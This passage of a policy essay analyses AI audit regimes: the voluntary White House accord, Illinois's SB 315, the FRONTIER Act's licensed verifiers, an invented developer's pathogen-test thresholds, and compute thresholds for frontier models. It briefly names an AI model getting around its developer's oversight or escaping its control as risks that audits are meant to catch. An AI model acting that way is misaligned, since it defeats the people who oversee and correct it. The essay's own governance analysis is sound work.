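| Aim to convene an independent committee of the board, which would review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The order of these steps is awkward. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check. The board committee may then meet to review compliance before the auditor has found anything, and the companies have only promised to "aim" for that meeting. An auditor could use the first month well, for example by helping the company see which standards an outsider could verify. But the deadlines only guarantee that six auditors will have contracts, which is much less useful than having audits done early.

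How much the head start matters depends on when one expects the danger. If the models of 2027 could help someone cause a catastrophe, a rough audit that spring may prevent more harm than a thorough one in 2028. If the serious danger is five years away, a year's delay does little harm, and it would be better to spend the time writing a law that covers everyone. People who believe AI is advancing very quickly therefore have a good reason to want voluntary audits now. If they are right, it would also be more dangerous for a company to drop its audit, so they have a reason to want a law soon afterwards.

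### How cheaply a mistake can be corrected

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote in July that rapid progress in AI requires a "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" approach to testing (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Hassabis was proposing an industry standards body led by the United States, but supporters of voluntary audit make the same point about tests. Most models may fail a test today and all may pass it next year, after which the test no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. If a statute names that test, developers have to keep paying for it until the legislature changes the law.

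A simple calculation shows when this matters. Suppose that a test stays useful for 12 months, and that people start to replace it only once it has stopped working. If the replacement takes *t* months, the test is useful for a share of the time equal to

12 / (12 + *t*).

The table uses illustrative values of *t* for three ways of changing a test.

| Who changes the test | Months needed | Share of the time that the test is useful |
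|---|---|---|
| A legislature, by amending a statute | 24 | 33% |
| A government agency, using powers in a statute | 6 | 67% |
| Companies, under a pledge | 3 | 80% |

The statute applies to every developer, while the pledge covers only those that sign and keep it. If the developers are equally risky, the pledge does more good than the slowest kind of law as long as at least 42 per cent of them keep it, because 42 per cent of 80 is about 33. That isn't a demanding condition. For the pledge to do more good than a law that lets an agency update the test, at least 83 per cent of developers would have to keep it. With six developers, the pledge would do less good than that law if two dropped out.

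The argument from reversibility is strong against statutes that fix technical details but much weaker against statutes that delegate them, as the laws now in force mostly do. California lets each developer choose its own tests and danger thresholds, and the European Commission can adjust the AI Act's compute threshold without new legislation. Some details are harder to change, such as the list of harms in Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk. But none of these laws makes the mistake of requiring a particular chemistry test.

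The calculation also assumes that the companies replace an obsolete test with a better one. Nobody outside a company has to agree when it changes its pledge, so the pledge is easy to weaken as well as to correct. A company that can change a test in three months can also drop one that its new model has just failed. California's law gives some protection against this by requiring developers there to publish and explain changes to their safety frameworks, but the accord's four layers include no such requirement.

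### What the accord leaves open

The accord leaves six matters for each company to settle with its auditor:

- **Who qualifies.** The accord names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out. Nor does it list any qualifications, so a company could hire a laboratory that specialises in testing dangerous capabilities, or an accounting firm that has never tested a model.
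- **What the audit covers.** The auditor must assess whether the controls are working. If a company has controls for released models but very few for models that only its own staff use, it could limit the audit to the released ones.
- **What the auditor may see.** An auditor with full logs and a version of the model without safeguards can check far more than one who receives a slide presentation. The accord doesn't guarantee either.
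- **Who reads the result.** The auditor reports to the board committee. The company doesn't have to publish the report or give it to the government.
- **When the audit must finish.** The companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for receiving the audit.
- **What follows a bad result.** The board committee should ensure that the company fixes the problems. But it doesn't have to delay a release until then, and no outside body will check whether the repair worked.

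The pledges that seven companies gave President Biden in 2023 called for third-party oversight of some AI systems, but they too did not detail who would carry it out, as O'Brien and Miller reported at the time.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects to these gaps as a group. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), he argues that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Görgen also objects that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Both describe the accord correctly, but a supporter could answer that nobody yet knows how best to audit a frontier developer. The six companies can try different methods, whereas a more detailed accord might have imposed the wrong one on all of them.

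This is a reasonable defence of leaving the scope and methods open, at least for a year or two, but it doesn't justify the lack of a promise to publish. People learn from an experiment only if they know the result, and if the reports stay with the boards, legislators who want to copy the best method won't know which it was. The companies could share the lessons at their regular meetings, but they would decide what to share. The defence doesn't justify the missing end date either, since a company learns little from an audit that never finishes. The signatories could close both gaps without choosing a method, by promising to publish at least a summary of each audit by a fixed date.

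### Government testing before release

A developer can also let the government test its model, as several already do through CAISI. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on voluntary federal review of frontier models before release. Government testing has two advantages over a private audit. Government staff may know of secret threats, such as the methods of a foreign intelligence service, and can test for them. They also aren't paid by the developer.

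By early September, the administration had not published the framework that explains how the review works. In a letter dated 9 September, a group of advocates urged Trump to release it. The letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from the AI policy advocacy organisation Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), praised the administration's efforts on AI but said that the framework "must be public and should be developed in a transparent manner". The advocates objected to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access.

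Officials have good reasons to keep part of such a process secret. Publishing their test questions on biological weapons would give attackers a list of useful topics and let developers train models to do well on those questions alone. But officials could safely publish the procedure itself, including which models the government reviews, how long a review takes and what happens when a model performs badly. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether a completed review means that the government found no serious danger, or only that it had the model for a few days.

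Secrecy also undermines one of the main arguments for the voluntary approach. Customers can't prefer a developer for its good review if they don't know what the review involved.

### Whether the market rewards an audit

Zuckerberg said the accord was meant to give "the American people and our customers confidence that the technology works" as the companies intend. If customers pay more for that confidence, a developer will want an audit for commercial reasons.

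Economists call a strong version of this argument unravelling. Suppose that four developers deserve safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30, that an audit costs very little, and that an auditor always finds the true score. Buyers who see no audits assume that every developer is average, at 60. The best developer publishes its audit to show that it is above average. The other three then average 50, so the developer with 70 publishes too. The remaining two average 40, so the developer with 50 also publishes. Buyers can then work out that the silent developer has the score of 30, so they know all four scores even though no company was forced to disclose anything.

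In data security, many business customers ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the supplier's controls over its customers' data. No general law requires the report, but a supplier without one may lose sales. So private buyers can make an audit nearly compulsory when they care about the result.

Customers care about data security because the data belongs to them, and they have no such stake in harm to strangers. A company that buys an AI model to answer customers' emails wants to know whether the model leaks its files and gives correct answers, and a developer could satisfy it with an audit of those things alone. Consistent with this, Human Resources Director advises employers in a headline to check for themselves the AI they use, because the accord isn't legally binding and names no auditors. An employer that does so may learn whether a hiring tool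 is biased, but it can't test whether the underlying model could escape its developer's control.

Insurers have more reason to care, because they may have to pay for an accident. But an insurer that can't estimate a risk may exclude it from the policy, and then it gains nothing from an audit. Investors would lose money if a catastrophe ruined the company, but they would also lose money if a long audit let a competitor release first, which is much more likely in any given year. Both groups have a real interest in safety audits, but it is probably too weak to make a developer accept an audit it would rather avoid.

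Public buyers are more promising, since a government is supposed to care about harm to people outside the contract. In July 2025, Trump signed an order that prevents the federal government from using AI models with what the White House calls "ideological biases or social agendas". The president could presumably set a similar condition for safety, so that agencies buy frontier models only from developers that have completed an external audit of a stated scope. The accord contains no such condition. If it did, a company could still refuse the audit but would lose its federal sales.

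The stated scope matters because unravelling depends on buyers being able to compare the audits. Suppose the developer with a score of 30 has ten important safety practices, of which three are good. If it may choose what the auditor examines, it can ask for an audit of only those three and receive a favourable, accurate report. The developer with a score of 90 pays for an audit of all ten, and the auditor finds a fault in one. Buyers who read both reports carefully will still prefer the second developer, but those who only ask whether a company had an audit and passed will prefer the first. If most buyers only ask that, the better developer has a reason to order a narrower audit next year.

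SOC 2 reports have the same weakness in a milder form. Security is always part of the examination, but the supplier decides which of its systems to include and whether to add subjects such as privacy. Large customers know this and read the scope description before they rely on the report. Omissions are easy to spot because accountants follow a common set of criteria. AI developers don't yet have such criteria. The companies could agree on them at the regular meetings the accord provides for, though those with the weakest practices would have a say in what was left out.

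## The case for audits required by law

A law can require every large developer to have an audit of a fixed scope and still leave the examination to private specialists. Supporters of this arrangement agree with advocates of binding rules that a company shouldn't be able to refuse an audit or limit it to its strongest practices. They also agree with advocates of voluntary audit that officials are usually the wrong people to carry it out, partly because of pay. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year and notes that Congress doesn't let civil servants earn that much.

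If the law required audits, private auditors might replace an outdated test as quickly as companies can under a voluntary pledge, and every developer would then face the new test. Auditors would take longer if they needed official approval for each new test, so this advantage depends on how much discretion the law gives them.

### From regulatory markets to licensed verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this kind of arrangement a "regulatory market", and proposed it for AI in 2019 with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. The government sets an outcome, such as a limit on the risk of some kind of accident, and licenses private firms to make sure developers achieve it. A developer must hire one of these firms but can choose which. The firms compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government can withdraw the licence of a firm that does the job badly.

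Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, objects that the government would have to do much of the work twice. To know whether an auditor's results are valid, officials need their own tests, which require the expertise they were hoping to hire. The duplication is real but probably smaller than Thomas suggests. Officials can repeat a sample of the tests, as a tax authority checks some returns. An auditor that doesn't know which tests they will repeat has a reason to get all of them right.

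Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a different incentive, called "private governance". A developer could choose whether to join a private body certified by the government, and joining would protect it from lawsuits. According to Thomas, if one member's safety failure led the government to decertify the body, every member would lose its protection. Careful companies would therefore avoid a lax body. Thomas points out that the plan also allows small specialist bodies, where a company has few fellow members to pressure it.

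The non-profit organisation Fathom turned these ideas into model legislation, a draft that any legislature can adopt. Under it, the government licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to assess AI developers. California's SB 813, which failed, would have set up a commission to license IVOs and set standards for them. It would also have given developers verified by an IVO some protection from lawsuits. Connecticut has opted for a pilot, which is a low-risk way to find out whether competent firms apply, and whether developers hire them, before a state relies on them.

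Protection from lawsuits is a poor way to attract developers to voluntary audits if the aim is to prevent catastrophes. If a catastrophe would bankrupt a company, the company gains little from a promise that victims won't sue. The protection is worth far more for ordinary accidents, where the public would be giving something up. SB 813 was also voluntary, so the least careful developer could have stayed out. A legislature that requires audits doesn't have to offer anything in return.

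### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. He said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The bill that the Illinois General Assembly passed requires developers above its compute and revenue thresholds to publish and follow a safety framework starting in January 2028. The framework must cover ten subjects, much like a framework under California's law. One subject is the risk from models that the company uses internally, such as a model getting around the company's oversight.

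The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements for its framework, the reports that accompany new models and the summaries of internal risk it sends to the state, and with the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any important departures and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has put senior people in charge of the framework and given them enough power to carry it out.

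An auditor doesn't need a licence, but it must be competent and have experience of employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, but may forbid it to take notes or copies and require it to read everything on the premises.

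Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it along with a summary. The developer can black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it describes and justifies what it has removed. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version. This is a large improvement on the White House accord, which allows a company to keep the whole report private. Like the accord, however, the law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. It requires only that the developer retain an auditor every year, and the developer can be fined if no audit takes place.

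The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including when a developer breaks its own framework. Private citizens can't sue under the law. A fine of this size would probably cost a company less than the audit, but a company that openly refused to be audited would also have to explain itself to its customers and investors, which may well matter more to it.

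### The FRONTIER Act's two checks

Illinois's auditor must say whether a developer complies with the law, and the law lets the developer choose its own danger thresholds. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a further check for the biggest companies. A broad draft they published in June 2026, the Great American AI Act, already included IVOs, to be licensed by the director of CAISI, the government's testing institute, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. The draft would also have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

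On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a bill drawn from that draft, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It has not become law, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the House referred it to two committees that day. Eleven other AI measures, or versions of them, may have been further along, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that no AI bill approved in committee had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Sources told Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that only a planned Senate bill had a chance before 2027, but talks on that bill stalled within weeks.

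The bill is still worth studying because it shows in detail how a legislature could require a judgement of adequacy. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) divides developers by revenue and AI spending. It requires large developers to have a yearly compliance audit, in terms that closely follow the Illinois law. Very large developers also need continuing assessment by an IVO.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
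|---|---|---|
| **Who needs it** | Large and very large developers | Very large developers only |
| **What the examiner decides** | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Whether the framework, safeguards and monitoring are good enough |
| **Who can carry it out** | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An IVO licensed by the Commerce Department |
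| **How often** | Every year | A report at least every six months |
| **Who receives the full report** | The developer | The Commerce Department and the developer, at the same time |

The assessment also covers models that only the developer's own staff use. After each report, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The developer must send the government a response that includes this opinion and publish a redacted version of the original report. If the IVO later learns something that makes a favourable finding wrong, it has seven days to report that.

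### One developer, two results

Larkfield is an invented developer, big enough to need both checks. Under its framework, a model is dangerous if it helps at least nine in ten untrained volunteers complete a set of laboratory steps needed to make a pathogen. The company adds no safeguards to models below that threshold. When Larkfield tests its new model, six in ten volunteers succeed with the model's help, compared with one in twenty without it. Two managers approve the release, as the framework requires, and the company publishes the result.

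| What Larkfield did | What the compliance auditor finds | What the IVO finds |
|---|---|---|
| Set the danger line at nine in ten | The line is in the published framework | The line is far too high |
| Ran the test and got six in ten | The company ran the test properly and counted correctly | A twelvefold increase calls for safeguards, and there are none |
| Had two managers approve the release | The right people signed | The framework gave the managers no reason to refuse |

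Larkfield passes the compliance audit with no faults but fails the adequacy assessment. Suppose a competitor sets its danger line at one in ten and promises five separate tests, but runs only four. The competitor may be much safer than Larkfield, but its compliance auditor has to report a departure from the framework. A developer that faces only a compliance audit therefore has a reason to promise less. Illinois's law has this weakness, although customers and journalists can read the published framework and criticise a low standard.

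The compliance audit is still useful, because a strict framework approved by an IVO achieves nothing if the company ignores it. Compliance is also easier to establish, since two auditors who see the same signatures and test logs should reach the same answer. Whether nine in ten is too high, however, is a matter of judgement, and Larkfield could find an expert to defend that figure.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

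The FRONTIER Act gives the IVO a standard for this judgement. Safeguards are acceptable if they are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. In its simplest form, with expected benefits *B*, a probability *p* of catastrophe and a loss *L* if it happens, the model passes when

*B* > *pL*.

Suppose the IVO estimates that Larkfield's model would add one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, which is close to the figures US agencies use, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. The model's expected benefits are $6 billion a year, so it fails. The IVO recommends a filter that blocks requests for help with pathogens and would remove 90 per cent of the risk. With the filter, the expected loss falls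 to $1 billion a year and the model passes.

Under this standard, a more useful model can have weaker safeguards. If the same model brought benefits of $15 billion, it would pass without the filter, even though 1,000 people a year would still be expected to die. The filter might cost only $100 million and prevent $9 billion of expected harm, but the definition doesn't require it because the benefits already outweigh the risk. Congress could correct this by also requiring any safeguard that costs clearly less than the harm it would prevent.

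The result also depends heavily on *p*, which nobody can measure well. If another IVO put the added chance of an attack at a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss would be $1 billion and Larkfield would pass without changing anything. Two honest experts could easily differ by that much about an event that has never happened, which is a good reason to distrust a verdict of "acceptable" that comes without the estimate behind it. Estimating *p* is still worthwhile, because any decision to allow a model on the market involves some view of how likely a disaster is, and writing down the estimate lets other people dispute it.

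If Larkfield failed the assessment, the IVO would have no power to stop a release. The bill would fine Larkfield up to $1 million a day for refusing the IVO access or failing to file its response, but it lists no fine for disagreeing with the IVO's recommendations. The Commerce Department would write the rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Until those rules exist, Larkfield's main problem would be a published finding that its safeguards are inadequate, which could also help anyone who later sued the company.

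### Why a verifier might be strict

A developer chooses its IVO, so a lenient one might attract more business. The bill's answer is the licence. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would approve each IVO's methods in advance and would have to revoke its licence on finding any of the following:

1. The plan that the IVO submitted is materially misleading or inaccurate.
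2. The IVO has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
3. A change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
4. Models that it verified don't have acceptable safeguards.
5. Technology has made its methods obsolete.
6. It has failed in its other duties under the bill, such as reporting on time.

Under an exception to the fourth ground, the IVO can keep its licence if it identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and can show that the developer failed to carry it out. This gives an IVO a reason to put its doubts about a model in writing, which counters an assessor's usual incentive to stay quiet in order to be hired again.

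The threat works only if somebody discovers that the IVO was wrong, and waiting for a catastrophe is a bad way to find out. Suppose a lax IVO allows the yearly chance of a disaster at one developer to rise from 1 to 2 per cent. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then 0.98 to the power of ten, or about 82 per cent, so most lax IVOs would keep a clean record for a decade. The Under Secretary can instead test the findings by ordering a further assessment, which the bill allows at any time. Such sampling answers Thomas's objection to regulatory markets, but it needs officials who can tell when a result looks wrong.

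Revoking a licence is also hard when few IVOs have one. If three developers use the same IVO and nobody else is qualified, revoking its licence leaves all three without an assessor. The bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are. A more serious gap in the bill is that the duty to hire an IVO begins only a year after the government licenses the first one that has capacity for a client. An administration that disliked the scheme could delay it indefinitely by rejecting every applicant as unqualified.

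### Emergency orders and state laws

The government keeps the power to stop a model. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary may suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. This power covers any developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue. An IVO that discovers such a risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

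The process starts with a provisional order, which can take effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing before the department, which must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time. Anyone who breaks an order faces a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

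The bill grants strong powers but also limits the government. Officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. That limit would have mattered in 2026. Thomas recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, and how the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, before informal negotiations ended both restrictions. A written finding with a fixed end date protects a company better than having to negotiate. However, courts could hear only constitutional claims until the order became final. Someone who shares Senator Cruz's preference for independent judges would probably want them involved sooner.

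In return for the federal duties, the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether this covers laws already in force, but the sponsors want a uniform standard, so they probably mean to displace Illinois's audit requirement as well. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and set conditions for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

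Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors argued for "one national standard" when they published the June draft. A single standard would spare developers from commissioning similar audits for several states. Illinois law addresses the same problem by telling the state agency to identify federal rules with equivalent audits and incident reporting, and letting developers satisfy Illinois by complying with those. The difference would matter if the federal scheme were weak in practice. Illinois keeps its own audit until there is an adequate replacement, whereas the FRONTIER Act would make states give up their audits even if the government never licensed an IVO. Unlike the June draft, the Act also sets no end date for the override.

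### Less licensing, or more

Anthropic has drafted a bill that gives the state a smaller role. Politico published the confidential text in October 2026. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Removing the licence would let more evaluators start work sooner, but it would also remove the main threat that keeps an IVO strict, which is losing its licence.

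The leaked draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic later called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Anthropic (2026) had been more careful in the public framework it released in June, writing that courts should read any such override narrowly and that complying with a federal law should not in itself protect a developer from liability under state law. The bargain in SB 813, by contrast, included protection from lawsuits.

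Others would expand the private role to include writing the rules. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that regulates American brokerage firms. Every such firm must join. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can fine them or expel them from the business, while a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves the rules and hears appeals. Thomas proposed a similar body for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June.

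Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed on 14 July with an essay calling for a standards body. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Demis Hassabis calls for testing of AI models by Standards Body* (2026) notes the plan's similarity to Thomas's. Developers would share each model with the body up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily, and Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop it, and the SEC would have overseen the new body (Fortune, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum*, 2026). The accord that the White House released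 in September did not create such a body.

Thomas argues that such a body's rules could keep up with the technology because insiders would write them, and that compulsory membership would stop a careless company from undercutting the rest. Minor rule changes, such as an updated test, could take effect quickly, while major ones would need the supervising agency's approval. Thomas would have an expanded CAISI supervise the body, because the SEC knows how to oversee private regulators but can't judge whether a model is dangerous.

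The companies could write rules to suit themselves. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while an AI body might have a dozen, each with great influence. Thomas would give independent governors a majority of two or three seats on the board, and FINRA's own board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. On a board like FINRA's, the industry needs to win over only two of the independents to carry a vote. The supervising agency's power to write a rule itself is therefore a more convincing protection than the make-up of the board. Hassabis's version is also weaker because a developer could ignore the body while participation remained voluntary.

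### Too burdensome, or too private

Some critics think compulsory audits would cost too much. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the act, answers that it covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and spares start-ups. His answer is convincing for the very large developers. If a company had three examinations a year, one compliance audit and two IVO reports, at $20 million each, the $60 million total would be less than 2 per cent of what even the smallest of these companies spends on AI.

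The objection is stronger for the smallest company in the "large" class, which might have revenue of only $17 million a year, less than the cost of a $20 million audit. Such a company must also be spending over $300 million a year on AI, so it could afford the audit while investors keep funding it, but the expense would not be trivial. There is also some waste for very large developers, because they need a compliance audit and their IVO must also report on whether they follow their frameworks, so two firms would examine the same question. Congress could let a good IVO report count as the compliance audit.

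Neither check has to finish before a model goes on sale, so the burden is mostly money and staff time. For people who worry more about safety, this timing is the problem, because Larkfield's model could be available for months before the IVO's next report. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. An auditor who arrives in December can't easily reconstruct why a manager ignored a warning in March if nobody wrote down the reason. The bill requires companies to keep audit reports for years, but it doesn't itself list the records they must create while training and testing a model. Adding such a list would cost little compared with the audits.

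Critics from the other side object that private firms would be doing the government's job, an argument close to the one AI Now and EPIC made to NTIA. An IVO that weighs 1,000 expected deaths against $15 billion of benefits is making a political decision, though nobody elected it and the developer pays it. American constitutional law also limits how much power Congress can give private bodies. Thomas explains that a private body's rules can't take effect without the government's approval.

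The FRONTIER Act largely avoids the legal problem by leaving final decisions to public officials. The Under Secretary approves the IVO's methods, and only the Secretary of Commerce can stop a model. But if an IVO finds a developer's safeguards inadequate, no one has to act on the finding. Giving its findings more force would make the IVO look more like an unelected regulator. One solution, which the bill does not include, is to require an official to accept or reject each adverse finding publicly and give reasons. The IVO would then provide the expertise, and voters would know which official to hold responsible for the decision.

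It also makes IVOs almost impossible to sue. People injured in a catastrophe could sue the IVO that assessed the model only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, because no small firm would assess a frontier developer if one honest mistake could cost it $100 billion. But the bill would protect a grossly careless IVO as fully as an unlucky one, and the careless IVO would normally lose its licence at most.

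## Whether size picks out the right developers

The duties described so far apply only to developers above a certain size, whether a government or a private auditor checks compliance. A good threshold would cover every company whose models could cause a catastrophe, and few others. Most of the laws base their threshold partly on training compute, and two recent findings suggest that the American compute threshold already misses some very capable models.

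### How to estimate training compute

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing a program, and training adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely.

For pretraining, engineers estimate the compute *C* from the number of weights, or parameters, *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

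*C* ≈ 6*ND*.

For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter by a number and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how a small change in each parameter would have improved the prediction, which takes about four more.

Suppose a model has 300 billion (3 × 10^11) parameters and learns from 15 trillion (1.5 × 10^13) tokens. Its pretraining takes

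6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^25 operations.

The model's training compute is nearly three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations but about a quarter of the 10^26 threshold used in California, New York and Illinois. The developer would have the EU's heavier duties for this model, but the three states would not count it as a frontier model.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and *N* should count only those. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2024 that its V3 model had 671 billion parameters, used 37 billion of them for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. Using the total by mistake would give 6.0 × 10^25, well above the European threshold.

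### What the formula leaves out

Reinforcement learning adds to the total. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. That is 2.4 × 10^12 operations per token for the 300-billion-parameter model, which would have to generate and learn from about 30 trillion tokens, twice as many as in pretraining, to bring the total to 10^26. The US laws count this computing. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act includes reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and any other substantial modification. But a regulator would need the developer's records to count it, because companies rarely publish how much reinforcement learning they do.

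The omission matters because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, compares models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 against 149. Companies measure loss on different texts, so comparing Claude's losses with OpenAI's would be unreliable, but each of these comparisons is between models from one company.

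Industry-wide evidence is similar. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its capability index have risen 90 per cent faster since April 2024, roughly when developers began to focus on reinforcement learning and on models that reason at length before answering.

Those models also benefit from computing that training thresholds don't count. The 300-billion-parameter model needs about 6 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer, and a thousand times as many if it first works through a million tokens of reasoning. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the shorter one can't, even though the model's training compute is the same. A distilled model can also be better than its own training compute suggests, because much of the computing went into the larger model it learned from.

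### Where the lines are

The table shows what makes a developer subject to each law's heavier duties. The state figures come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The table also includes the FRONTIER Act's two tiers and the proposal Anthropic published in June.

| Law or proposal | Training compute of a model | Size of the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | No test |
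| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million revenue in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | More than 10^26 | More than $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending over 36 months |
| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10^25 | More than $500 million AI revenue or more than $1 billion AI research spending a year |

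The European threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk, which a provider can rebut by showing that its model exceptionally poses none. The tests in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act miss developers that spend heavily but have no revenue, a gap that a legislature could fix by changing one word. For example, a laboratory that raised $6 billion from investors, spent it all over three years on a single very capable model and sold nothing would not count as a large developer, however dangerous the model. Anthropic's proposal would cover it, because a company can qualify by revenue or by spending.

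### Capable models below the line

Kaplan says most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set records for capability. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, that this figure includes reinforcement learning.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more. If so, Anthropic has trained at least one frontier model in the legal sense and remains a large developer under the state laws. Even then, the risk report that California requires at release would not apply to a record-breaking model below the threshold.

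A new competitor could avoid the duties altogether. Kaplan expects that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the paper. A company that did this from its founding would never become a frontier developer under the American definition, so Illinois would not require it to have an audit even if it had billions of dollars in revenue.

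### How fast the line goes out of date

Kaplan attributes the low figures to better algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure this kind of progress. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and then modelled how a model's place on the scale, *S*, depends on its training compute, *F*:

*S* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

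Here *k* is how much capability extra computing buys, and *b* represents the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a family share a training method and differ mainly in compute. This gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

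e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

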